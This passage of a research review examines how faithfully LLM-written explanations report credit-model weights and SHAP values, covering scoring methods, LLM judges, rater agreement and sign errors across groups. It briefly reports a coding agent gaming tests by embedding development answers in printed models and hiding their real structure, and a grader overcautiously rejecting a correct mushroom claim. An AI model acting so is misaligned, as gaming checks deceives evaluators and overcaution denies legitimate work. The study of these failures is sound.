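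Studies also differ in how they score blanks. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave them out of the calculation, but He and Martens count them as correct, which would raise the loan letter's value accuracy from 67% to 75%. Under their rule, a letter with no numbers would have perfect value accuracy. The two studies' figures are therefore not directly comparable, even though the scores have the same names.

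Neither version penalises a letter for mentioning fewer features. "Your income did most to lower our estimate" is correct in rank and direction according to the table above, so it scores 100% on both, but it gives a refused applicant no reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues score completeness separately, following a taxonomy from *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models* (Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues, 2025). All five of their LLMs mentioned at least 94% of the top three features, so omissions probably did little to inflate the accuracy scores. However, their completeness score covers only those three features.

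### Reasons that are not in the table

The remark in the loan letter about keeping track of money has no counterpart in the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such a statement an assumption. They treat it as a matter of plausibility, not faithfulness, and their prompt actually asks for it. Their extractor lists the assumptions, and they tried to score each one by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a piece of text:

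$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and pᵢ is the probability the language model assigned to token i, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

Perplexity worked as a measure of reasonableness for isolated sentences. "Exercise is unhealthy" had nearly three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", and when the researchers edited 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But the measure failed on whole texts that LLMs wrote from deliberately reversed tables. For two of the four LLMs, the assumptions in those texts had lower perplexity than those in the normal texts, perhaps because the LLMs wrote assumptions that made an absurd table sound sensible.

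He and Martens tried perplexity in a pilot but dropped it because the results were uninformative. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) add that repetition can artificially lower perplexity, and that tautological text with no explanatory content can match or beat real explanations on such measures.

The remark about money sounds reasonable but supports a claim with the wrong sign, so even a perfect measure of plausibility would not flag it. A lender may find the extractor's list of assumptions more useful than any score computed from it, because the list would be empty for a letter based only on the formula.

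Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also measured how closely each text resembled one a person wrote from the same table. This similarity is a poor test of faithfulness, because reversing the table changed nearly every rank and most of the directions but lowered the average similarity by at most about 0.01, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

### Explingo's grader

Another approach is to show an LLM both the table and the text and ask it for a grade. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, built a system of this type, also for SHAP values. It grades texts on four qualities:

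- **Accuracy** is 1 if everything the text states is correct and 0 otherwise. Leaving things out costs nothing.
- **Completeness** is 2 if the text gives every feature with its value and direction, 1 if it mentions every feature but lacks some values or directions, and 0 if a feature is missing.
- **Fluency**, from 0 to 4, is how closely the style matches up to five examples that the user has written.
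- **Conciseness**, also from 0 to 4, comes from a word count. A text gets full marks up to a chosen number of words per feature and zero at twice that number.

The loan letter would get 0 for accuracy and 1 for completeness. With a limit of ten words per feature, its 62 words would get 1.8 for conciseness. In their experiments, Zytek and colleagues rescaled each quality to a maximum of 4 and added them up for a total out of 16. A single accurate, well-phrased sentence about one feature can therefore score 12, the same as an accurate and complete letter that is twice the word limit. The total measures overall quality for a particular user, and only the accuracy grade bears on faithfulness.

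To validate that grade, the researchers labelled 50 pairs of tables and texts, including eight texts with a wrong value and eight with a wrong direction. GPT-4o matched the human label for 48 of the 50. It wrongly passed one of the 16 faulty texts and wrongly failed one of the 34 accurate ones. On completeness, it matched the human label for 48 of another 50 pairs.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until agreement on the same pairs reached at least 95%. An early version of the prompt regularly missed a wrong direction when the values were right, which is the mistake in the letter about the checking account. It also rejected accurate texts that left out some values. The researchers had to add explicit instructions to fix both problems.

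The grader did worse on some new material. It rejected a correct statement that a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills made it more likely to be poisonous. The researchers speculate that safety training had made the LLM overcautious about mushrooms. In another dataset, on malicious PDF files, the grader gave every text zero for accuracy under the two best prompt settings, probably because the texts used comparisons such as "the larger file size" and it had no averages to check them against. It would also need averages to check a loan letter that mentions a "below-average income".

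Zytek and colleagues once proposed a middle grade for explanations that are accurate but misleading. They dropped it because neither people nor LLMs could apply it consistently.

A grade of 0 also doesn't identify which claim was wrong. The LLM judge in *From XAI to Stories* (2026) has the same limitation, because it works through a checklist of names, values and relationships but gives one overall rating of factual accuracy. An extractor leaves a record that a person can inspect and correct. It also isn't given the right answer, so the answer can't influence what it extracts.

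The reliability of an LLM judge depends on what it is judging. In *SimXAI* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to the output of an explanation tool. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three LLMs rated the trustworthiness of self-explanations. Two of them agreed closely (correlation 0.86), but the third agreed with neither. None of the three models' ratings correlated significantly with those in a user study. Trustworthiness is a much vaguer quality than a match with a table, so this poor result is only weak evidence against extraction.

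### How well people agree

Human labels are the standard for all these automatic methods, but people don't always agree either. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues recruited nine AI experts and eleven laypeople to rate answers to questions about loan and diabetes predictions. Each of the 20 excerpts from real conversations had one answer from a fixed template and another from an LLM. Participants could see the information behind each answer and had instructions to count anything beyond it as incorrect. They rated factual correctness and three other qualities from 1 to 5.

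Agreement on factual correctness was close to zero. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.018 for the experts and 0.036 for the laypeople, and these figures include only the three people in each group who agreed most. Agreement on whether the answers were useful was much higher, at 0.556 for the experts and 0.421 for the laypeople. The low scores for factual correctness may be partly because most of those ratings were high, since alpha can be low when ratings vary little.

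The experts rated the LLM's answers much lower than the templates for the five excerpts about SHAP values, with averages of 2.35 and 4.55. The laypeople's averages were 3.29 and 3.91, a difference that was not statistically significant, and they still preferred the LLM's answers overall. The researchers had flipped the axis of the SHAP chart to make it easier for people to read, and the LLM sometimes used the usual convention even though they had told it about the change. Some participants also couldn't see the charts because of a technical fault. There were only 20 expert ratings of each kind of SHAP answer, so the result is better evidence of the danger of unclear sign conventions than of how often LLMs misread SHAP tables.

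People agree better when they answer yes or no and have something definite to check against. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), experts judged whether 1,756 LLM explanations of software bugs and their fixes were correct. They had the faulty program, the developer's fix and, where available, material such as bug reports. Two people labelled each explanation, and a third joined the discussion if they disagreed or were unsure. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78, and 69.3% of the explanations were judged incorrect. The study covers software bugs rather than loan models, but it gives an idea of how long such labelling takes. Each label took about three minutes, and the whole set took 178 hours.

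Training the raters also helps. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), three experts answered yes-or-no questions about explanations of predictions for students. After a one-hour workshop, they agreed with each other on 48 explanations with a kappa of 0.71. GPT-4o's answers matched theirs 94.68% of the time on average, but it was noticeably stricter on one type of explanation, where agreement fell to 82%.

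Checking the loan letter against its table is an even narrower task than any of these. Two clerks would have little reason to disagree about whether "raised" matches a minus sign. The low agreement that Feustel and colleagues found is a good reason not to ask people for a general rating of correctness, but not a reason to doubt labels for individual claims.

### What a high score establishes

A high sign accuracy means that the directions in the text match the directions in a particular table. Somebody has to choose the table, and the same loan letter scores differently against each of the four rankings computed earlier:

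| Table taken as correct | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from zero | 0% | 75% |
| Centred contributions | 50% | 50% |
| Weight × standard deviation | 25% | 75% |
| Raw weights | 50% | 75% |

Sign accuracy changes only because the direction of income depends on the baseline, while the claim about the checking account is wrong in every row. Readers can't tell these two kinds of error apart if a study reports only one set of scores, so the scorer should use the same baseline as the text.

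Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the SHAP table is faithful to the model. Anyone with a logistic regression's weights and feature averages can check that assumption, but for the random forests in these studies, a perfect score means only that the LLM copied the table correctly.

High averages can also hide a large number of faulty letters. In the set of 100 texts that He and Martens started from, average accuracy was 90.0% for rank, 95.8% for sign and 99.0% for value, but 31 of the texts contained at least one error according to the extractor. Some of those were extraction mistakes, and the researchers had deliberately picked the worst of four batches. Still, each text made up to twelve scorable claims, and a letter with one reversed sign misleads the applicant even if its other claims are correct. The share of letters with no errors would be more useful to a lender than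 the average accuracy. The averages also count every claim equally, so reversing the sign of the largest contribution lowers the average by the same amount as reversing the sign of the smallest.

People don't get perfect scores either. Members of Ichmoukhamedov's team wrote texts from the same tables, and these scored 94% to 97% for rank, about 97% for sign and 93% to 95% for value, depending on the extraction run. A model that scores in the mid-nineties is therefore doing roughly as well as careful human writers.

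None of these scores measures whether a letter helps its reader. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) investigated that question in five experiments on energy forecasting. A score also applies only to tables like the ones in the test. Sign accuracy dropped steeply when Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs in the tables they gave the LLMs, so a high score on tables that agree with common sense is weak evidence that an LLM would correctly report a counterintuitive weight, such as the −0.4 for having no checking account.

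## What language models report with the weights in front of them and without

An LLM that has a model's weights, or a ranking computed from them, only has to report them correctly. Without them, it has to infer the weights or guess. Geng and colleagues tested both situations on the same consumer loans.

### Copying a ranking and guessing one

For each of 500 loans, the researchers ranked the 24 features of their logistic regression by the size of each contribution, measured from zero. They gave this ranking to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to return it. They repeated the task with SHAP rankings from XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, for a total of 3,000 outputs. The three LLMs made no mistakes on the logistic regression and only one on XGBoost, where Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

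This task was much easier than writing a letter. The list contained only feature names, without weights, signs or sizes, and the LLMs had instructions to copy the order exactly and not to rearrange it using their knowledge of credit. As Geng and colleagues point out, the reply was also just a list, so it could not contain a sign error or an invented reason. A short program could have done the same job. Geng and colleagues leave a harder test for future work, in which the LLM would see a borrower's data next to a deliberately shuffled ranking and might correct it.

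In the second task, the LLMs saw the borrower's 24 values and the predicted probability of default, but no ranking or weights. They had to name the four features that contributed most. In some runs, the prompt also included two worked examples, each showing another borrower and the correct four features. The table gives the results for the logistic regression, where an overlap of 1 means all four names were right. The last row gives the calculated overlap for picking four names at random.

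| | Overlap, no examples | No name right, no examples | Overlap, two examples | All four right, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 155 of 500 | 0.515 | 13 of 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 381 of 500 | 0.415 | 3 of 500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 366 of 498 | 0.182 | 0 of 500 |
| Random choice | 0.167 | 228 of 500 | 0.167 | 0 of 500 |

Without examples, GPT-4-turbo scored slightly above chance, and Claude and Gemini scored far below it. Random guessing would have produced scores close to chance, so these two models consistently favored features that the reference ranking places low.

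The reference ranking is probably part of the reason. A sample ranking in the paper starts with the borrower's highest and lowest FICO scores (the standard American credit score), followed by the loan's sub-grade and the borrower's income. The debt-to-income ratio comes 11th, the interest rate 17th and past delinquencies 21st. When contributions are calculated as weight times value, even an ordinary FICO score can produce a large contribution because scores run to several hundred points. A borrower with no delinquencies gets exactly zero for that feature. Centred contributions would have compared each value with the average for its feature, and the order might have been closer to what a credit analyst or an LLM would expect.

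The two FICO scores are also nearly the same feature. They differ by four points for every borrower whose profile Geng and colleagues print, yet they can take up two of the four places. An LLM that lists the credit score as one factor can match only one of them.

Even with a better reference, the LLMs could not have worked out the answer, because infinitely many sets of weights fit one borrower's values and one probability. The scores without examples therefore measure how closely an LLM's assumptions about a typical credit model match this one. They are a good reason not to ask for an explanation without supplying the weights, but they are weak evidence of how well an LLM would read the weights if it had them.

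The worked examples raised the overlap for all three LLMs, though much less for Gemini. However, copying feature names from the examples could account for a large part of the gain. The examples were the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data. For the low-risk borrower, who reported an income of $6 million and wanted to borrow $5,000, the correct features were income, the two FICO scores and the sub-grade, which are also the top four in the sample ranking. An LLM that copied them would have got a perfect score on that loan without using any information about the borrower. A program that always gives the same four names would be a fairer baseline than random choice.

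When the LLMs were asked to rank all 24 features, the results fit this suspicion. With worked examples, the top five from GPT-4-turbo and Claude had overlaps of 0.609 and 0.536 with the true top five, compared with 0.208 by chance. But the order of the features that appeared in both lists was almost unrelated to the true order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.10 for GPT-4-turbo and −0.14 for Claude. Both LLMs seem to have learned which features tend to rank high in this model, but not how they ranked for a particular borrower. Gemini never returned a complete ranking and often stopped after one or two names.

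Without examples, the LLMs matched XGBoost's top four slightly better than the logistic regression's on average, with overlaps of 0.102 to 0.233. Geng and colleagues suggest that XGBoost, which predicts defaults better, also relies on factors closer to general credit knowledge. The difference could also come from the baselines, because SHAP values measure each feature from an average, while the logistic regression's contributions start from zero. Scoring the same answers against centred contributions would show which explanation is right.

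### Reading a model from its printed form

LLMs do better when the model itself is in the prompt. The first tests of this used generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. A logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 such curves as lists of numbers and asked questions about them. GPT-4 read the correct value off a curve in 64 of 75 attempts, and GPT-3.5 in 3. GPT-4 found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves, and GPT-3.5 in 9. GPT-4 also recognised 11 of 12 monotonic curves, which only rise or only fall, but it wrongly labelled 9 of 50 other curves as monotonic, though most of those 9 were close to monotonic.

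Many of GPT-4's reading errors involved numbers with many decimal places. One model of pneumonia deaths, at 43,592 tokens, was also too long for GPT-4's context window, so the researchers gave GPT-4 one curve at a time. By comparison, the weights of a logistic regression with 24 features fit on half a page.

Bordt and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was describing the model or relying on background knowledge. They took a model of survival on the Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male raised the log-odds of survival, and called the finding counterintuitive. Its description also matched the model when they turned all the curves of a flower classifier upside down. They tested only two examples and call their evidence "far from conclusive". Their results also contrast with the steep drop in sign accuracy that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues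 found when they reversed whole tables.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, ran a much larger test, and theirs includes raw weights. They wanted to design prediction models that LLMs can read easily, so they needed a way to measure readability. They wrote 200 tests, each of which generates artificial data, fits a model to it and prints the model as text. An LLM sees only this text and one question. Its answer passes if it is close enough to the true value. The models predict a quantity and not a probability, so the logistic function plays no part, but most of the questions have a counterpart in the loan example:

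| Type of question | Number of tests | Counterpart for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Does income raise or lower the log-odds? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What are the log-odds for an applicant with these values? |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | How much do the log-odds change with two more missed payments? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | What income would bring the log-odds down to −2.2? |
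| Structural understanding | 28 | Can someone compute the result in ten steps or fewer? |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | What does the model predict if the real relationship is curved or has steps? |

Singh and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a ridge regression that prints as

$$y = 2.98\,x_0 + 1.97\,x_1 + 0.03\,x_2 + 0.01$$

The LLM answers three of the four questions in the illustration correctly but fails the counterfactual one, which asks what value of x₀ would produce a given prediction. This is an inverse problem, because the LLM has to work backwards from the output to an input. With the other inputs fixed, it takes a subtraction and a division. (The figures in the illustration don't fit together. The paper gives 2.18 as the value that produces a prediction of 8.50 when the other inputs are zero, but in the printed equation 2.18 produces 6.51, and 8.50 requires 2.85.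 The illustration may combine numbers from different tests.)

A refused applicant might likewise ask how much more income would bring their risk down to 10%. That risk corresponds to log-odds of −2.197, which is 0.197 below the applicant's −2.0. Each extra 1,000 dollars of income lowers the log-odds by 0.02, so the applicant would need about 9,900 dollars more, for an income of about 59,900. Singh and colleagues attribute the LLM's failure to the form of the model. The equation contains everything needed for the answer, but a small decision tree would be easier to work backwards from because it lists the possible predictions at the ends of its branches.

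### What a pass rate of 69% means

Singh and colleagues used 43 of the tests during development and held back the other 157. With GPT-4o as the reader, ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the held-out tests, more than any of the other 15 standard models they tried. TabPFN, a neural network, predicted best of the standard models but passed only 17%.

The 69% reflects both GPT-4o's mistakes and the limits of a straight line, so the remaining 31% isn't the rate at which GPT-4o misread the weights. Some tests use data with curves, steps or interactions, and for some tests the correct answer comes from the function that generated the data, not from the fitted model. A linear regression fitted to a wave-shaped relationship will give wrong answers however well the LLM reads it. Other questions ask where the predictions level off, which they never do in a linear model with non-zero weights.

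The paper doesn't give separate linear regression results for questions with and without the weights in view. Its pass rates for each kind of question pool hundreds of models, including decision trees and neural networks. In the pooled held-out tests, GPT-4o named the most influential feature correctly 88% of the time but got the effect of a change of several units right only 19% of the time. The gap suggests that naming a feature is easier than calculating an effect, but it could also reflect how the other models print.

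Singh and colleagues also ran the procedure with a newer reader, GPT-5.4, and linear regression again passed 69% of the held-out tests. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printed text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o tended to guess and was sometimes right by luck. Declining lowers the pass rate, but it is better than guessing when an LLM writes to loan applicants. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, so current LLMs may well do better.

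The printed weights need checking too. A coding agent (an LLM that writes and runs programs) repeatedly redesigned the models to make them more accurate and more readable, and some of its designs print a simple linear equation but predict with something more complicated. In one demonstration, the true effect of a feature was 0.3 per unit below zero and 1.5 per unit above it. The printed text, under the heading "Ridge Regression", gave a single weight of 1.54, while a second stage missing from the text corrected the predictions. This type of model passed 71% of the held-out tests, slightly more than real linear regression. An LLM could repeat the printed equation perfectly and still be wrong about the model whenever the feature is negative.

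Singh and colleagues also found outright cheating. Some of the agent's models did much better on the development tests than on the held-out ones, and manual inspection showed that these models often printed the answers to the development questions as part of their description.

### How much of the difficulty is arithmetic

An LLM that answers immediately has to do all the multiplication and addition without writing anything down. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, show how much difference writing out the steps makes. They gave five small open LLMs a logistic regression with eight inputs and no intercept, and asked whether the weighted sum was above zero. The prompt contained five solved cases with working that showed the weights. The LLMs had already been trained on logistic regressions with different weights.

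The LLMs chose the right class 46% to 52% of the time when they had to answer at once, which is no better than chance, and 99% to 100% of the time when they wrote out each product and kept a running total. The weights and inputs were the same in both conditions, so the LLMs failed because they skipped the working, not because they misread the numbers. They had been trained to lay out exactly these steps, and an LLM without that training might do so less reliably.

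The correct written calculations also didn't explain the LLMs' own quick answers. Most of the calculations described the logistic regression accurately and reached the right class, but the same LLM's immediate answer matched that class only about half the time. Cahlik and colleagues largely removed the mismatch by training LLMs to write a short list of intermediate results first and to base both the answer and the explanation on it. Those LLMs learned a single fixed set of weights, so the improvement may not carry over to a new model whose weights are given in the prompt.

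An LLM that can run code can use a few lines of Python to multiply the weights by the applicant's values, apply the logistic function and solve for the income that would bring the risk below 10%. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the LLM had only the printed text, so its calculation errors are weak evidence of how a system with a code tool would perform.

Code would not fix everything, however, because some of the problems are not arithmetic. A program will rank the features from whichever baseline the LLM chooses, and centred contributions require averages that the weights don't provide. After the calculation, the LLM still has to describe the sign correctly in words.

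The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 doesn't show how much arithmetic matters. GPT-5.4 writes longer reasoning before it answers, which should reduce arithmetic errors, yet linear regression's pass rate stayed the same. Fewer lucky guesses may have offset the gain from better arithmetic, or most of the remaining failures may come from questions that a linear model can't pass. A useful experiment would give a current LLM the weights, the feature averages and a code tool, and report the results for linear models separately.

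### Working out the weights from behaviour

An LLM can learn something about a model without seeing its weights by looking at how it treats different inputs. Kroeger and colleagues tested this with their 16 altered versions of each case. The features were named with letters, so GPT-4 could not use knowledge of credit or crime. The researchers compared its list of top features with the raw coefficients. Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. The table shows averages over 100 cases per dataset, with a prompt that told GPT-4 to assess the features one at a time.

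| Dataset | GPT-4, feature agreement | GPT-4, rank agreement | SHAP, rank agreement | Random, rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Recidivism | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Credit card default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Adult income | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

GPT-4 did much better than chance, so it extracted information from the 16 examples. SHAP scored lower than GPT-4 because SHAP values depend on how far a case is from the average as well as on the weights, so they are not supposed to reproduce the ranking of the raw coefficients. Its lower score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 explains a logistic regression better. Methods based on the model's gradient scored almost perfectly because the gradient of a linear model is proportional to its weights.

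Another method in the comparison multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. For a logistic regression, this gives the same ranking as the contributions measured from zero, which Geng and colleagues treat as the correct answer. On the income data, the method's top feature matched the largest coefficient in only 2 of 100 cases. An explanation that perfectly matched Geng and colleagues' reference could therefore score close to zero on Kroeger and colleagues' test, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

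Some of GPT-4's mistakes had little to do with the model it was explaining. With a shorter prompt, it named the right top feature in only about 1% of the recidivism cases. Kroeger and colleagues explain that several features had similar importance, and GPT-4 tended to list such features in alphabetical order. GPT-4's answers also got worse when it was given more examples, whereas the accuracy of LIME, a program that fits a simple linear model to altered versions of a case, doesn't fall as the number of versions grows. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had trouble with long prompts, which may be less true of newer LLMs.

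Kroeger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 a few cases together with finished rankings from an existing explanation method and asked it to continue. When the rankings were based on the gradient, GPT-4 only had to repeat the list in the examples, because the gradient of a logistic regression gives the same ranking for every case. Its rank agreement with the coefficients was at least 0.99 on the blood donation and recidivism data. Agreement was lower on the datasets with more features, and therefore longer lists, at 0.90 for credit card default and 0.80 for income.

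An LLM that can query the model and see exact probabilities could do much better by calculating the weights. It could ask for the loan applicant's current risk, 11.9%, and the risk with one more missed payment, 23.1%. Converted to log-odds, these are −2.0 and −1.2, and the difference of 0.8 is the weight of a missed payment. One query for each of the other features would give the remaining weights, and subtracting every feature's contribution from the applicant's log-odds would leave the intercept. The LLM would need to convert the probabilities carefully, which is easy with a code tool, but it wouldn't need to know anything about lending.

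*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) uses a similar calculation as a baseline. In that study, an LLM queries medical risk models to find planted flaws. The methods it is compared with include an ordinary least-squares fit to the model's log-odds, with curves for the continuous inputs, and a search program written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw. Such comparisons are particularly important for linear models, because a short program can recover the weights without an LLM.

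### Agreement with another model's weights

Some researchers use a logistic regression to judge how an LLM explains its own answers. Patil (2025) calls this approach RACE in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*. Patil asked DeepSeek-R1 to sort texts into categories and give its reasons, then trained a logistic regression on the same task with words and word pairs as features. For each text, he checked how many of the five features that most influenced the logistic regression appeared in the LLM's reasons. He counted features that supported the category separately from those that contradicted it.

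On short encyclopedia descriptions, DeepSeek-R1's reasons mentioned 52% of the supporting features when its answer was correct and 30% when it was wrong. For contradicting features, the figures were 12% and 21%. News articles and film reviews showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The first version of the paper also included a dataset with 27 emotions, where the reasons mentioned 28% of the supporting features when the answer was correct and 27% when it was wrong.

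These results show that the reasons are related to words useful for the task, but not that DeepSeek-R1 relied on those words. An LLM could choose a category in some other way and then give the most distinctive words in the text as its reasons. When its answer was wrong, many of those words would point to a different category, so the same pattern could appear. Patil acknowledges this limit in a later version and describes the scores as measuring agreement with an outside reference, not faithfulness to the LLM's own decision process.

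The later version adds a more direct test on the news articles. Deleting the supporting features reduced the LLM's accuracy to 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after deleting random features. Deleting the contradicting features raised it to 87.7%. The contradicting features clearly affected the LLM's answers, but the supporting ones had only a small effect. Because the test measures changes in the LLM's answers, even a large effect would not show whether its reasons for a particular text were the real ones.

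Low agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. DeepSeek-R1 can use word order and context, which a logistic regression on single words and word pairs mostly misses, so a faithful account of its decision might mention none of the five features.

The same problem would arise between two logistic regressions. Suppose two lenders used different versions of the earlier model with overlapping counts of missed payments, one with weights of 0.8 and 0 and the other with 2.0 and −1.2. A letter saying that the bureau's late payment counted in the applicant's favour would be true for the second model and false for the first, so checking it against the wrong lender's weights would give the wrong result.

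## Reversed signs, invented reasons and causal claims

The loan model gives having no checking account a weight of −0.4, so a missing account lowers the estimate. An LLM writing the refusal letter sees this number, the feature's name and the lender's decision to refuse the applicant. The name and the refusal could both lead it to write, wrongly, that the missing account counted against the applicant, because a missing account sounds like a warning sign and refusal letters normally list what counted against someone. The applicant's income also lowered the estimate (measured from zero), but an LLM is less likely to get this wrong because the number agrees with common sense.

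Most of the evidence on this failure comes from SHAP tables, not raw weights.

### How often the sign comes out wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They sampled 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, covering loans in Germany, promotions in Saudi Arabia, remedial classes in Portugal and law school admissions in the United States. Five LLMs each used the three largest SHAP values from a random forest to explain every decision, producing 2,000 texts in total. The table shows the percentage of directions that each LLM stated correctly.

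| | Loans | Promotions | Remedial classes | Law school | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 91.7 | 95.3 | 94.4 |
| Mistral Large | 81.0 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 97.3 | 89.7 |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 92.8 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 89.2 | 71.2 |

With three features per text, GPT-4o mini made nearly one sign error per text on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about one in every 24 texts. All five models stated at least 92.9% of the feature values correctly, so the weaker models could copy numbers but had trouble describing how a value affected the prediction.

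The loan data had the lowest average sign accuracy. Three values account for 43% of its sign errors: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. All three counted in the applicant's favour, although they sound bad. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time, which is below even Claude's 98.0% average for the dataset.

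The prompt also showed how common each value was among accepted applicants, which should have helped. In one text, Claude noted that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same "critical" history, and correctly told the applicant that this history had worked in their favour.

Across the four datasets, 86% of the sign errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models made this error on 51% to 59% of the favourable features, and Claude on 3%. The 86% figure does not show why the LLMs made the mistake, because every text explained an unfavourable decision. Reliance on common sense and a bias towards reasons for refusal would often have produced the same error.

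### Expectation and justification

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty texts and found evidence of both. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Its explanations reflected this general belief about careers rather than the number in the prompt.

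In the student data, the problem was often that no listed feature supported the decision. For a third of the students sent to remedial classes, all three listed features pushed towards passing. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B presented some of these features as risks. Students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

Such cases can arise without any fault in the model, because the threshold for remedial classes was only a 10% risk of failing. The loan model would produce them too if the lender lowered its limit to 5%. An applicant who is average on every feature has a 5.4% risk, so the lender would refuse them even though all their centred contributions are zero. A faithful letter would have to explain that the limit is strict and that nothing in particular counted against the applicant. An LLM told to name the most important reasons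 has no obvious way to say this.

GPT-4o mini also sometimes replaced an employee's actual value with the most common value among accepted employees and adapted its explanation to fit. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

One credit case shows how hard it can be to tell the two causes apart. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave feature attributions to phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predictive model, an ensemble of decision trees and a neural network, predicted a 94% risk of default. The prompt listed the four main drivers, each with a signed number and the words "increases risk" or "decreases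 risk".

Phi-2 named four factors and said that all four raised the risk. According to the attributions, only renting did, while age, income and the purpose of the loan lowered it. Phi-2 also left out the loan amount, whose attribution was almost three times as large as any other. According to the paper's introduction, Phi-2 reversed three of the four drivers it was given, but the paper's audit notes that age was not among those four. Phi-2 apparently took age from the applicant's profile, which was also in the prompt.

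Pratama and Tseng attribute the reversals to phi-2's prior beliefs about credit, such as that high incomes are good and ventures are speculative. This explanation fits the venture but not the income, because a belief that high incomes are good would have led phi-2 to give the correct direction. Justification is a better explanation, since phi-2 presented everything it mentioned as a reason for the high risk.

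They also point out that the sign of income's attribution varied between applicants, with the more common sign appearing in only 53% of cases. We would expect this even from a perfectly linear model, because a centred contribution changes sign at the average income. This variation does not explain why an LLM would report the wrong sign for a particular applicant.

This single case, with a small, old model, shows that stating the direction in the prompt in both words and numbers doesn't always prevent an error. Pratama and Tseng stress that it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

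### Who receives the faulty explanations

Sign errors that depend on particular feature values affect some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. GPT-4o mini nearly always reversed the sign for that value, so it got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men. It got the direction right for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older employees.

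Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini was reacting to age itself by changing only the stated age of the younger employees. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 34% to 32%. The LLM made the same mistake about anyone with a short career, and young people and women were more likely to have short careers.

Hiding sex and age from the LLM therefore doesn't solve the problem, and it made accuracy worse for some groups. GPT-4o mini stated 95.6% of women's feature values correctly when the prompt included attributes such as sex and age, and 84.2% when it did not. When the prompt left out health, Mistral Large's sign accuracy still differed between students in good health (92%) and those in poor health (83%), whose features more often all pointed towards passing.

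The researchers found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or prompt versions, none of them involving Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. These two models rarely got signs wrong, so they made few errors that could differ between groups. However, Claude's use of disclaimers did differ by race. When the prompt disclosed race, 38% of its texts for non-white law school applicants stated that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. The disclaimer was true, but the texts were limited to 250 words, and those with a disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

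### Tables reversed on purpose

The German loan data contain only a few counterintuitive values. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues created many more by altering SHAP tables from random forests before showing them to LLMs. They flipped the signs of the SHAP values for the four features in each table and reversed the features' order of importance, but kept the feature values, averages and descriptions. For example, an LLM might read that scoring five goals had reduced a football team's chance of an award.

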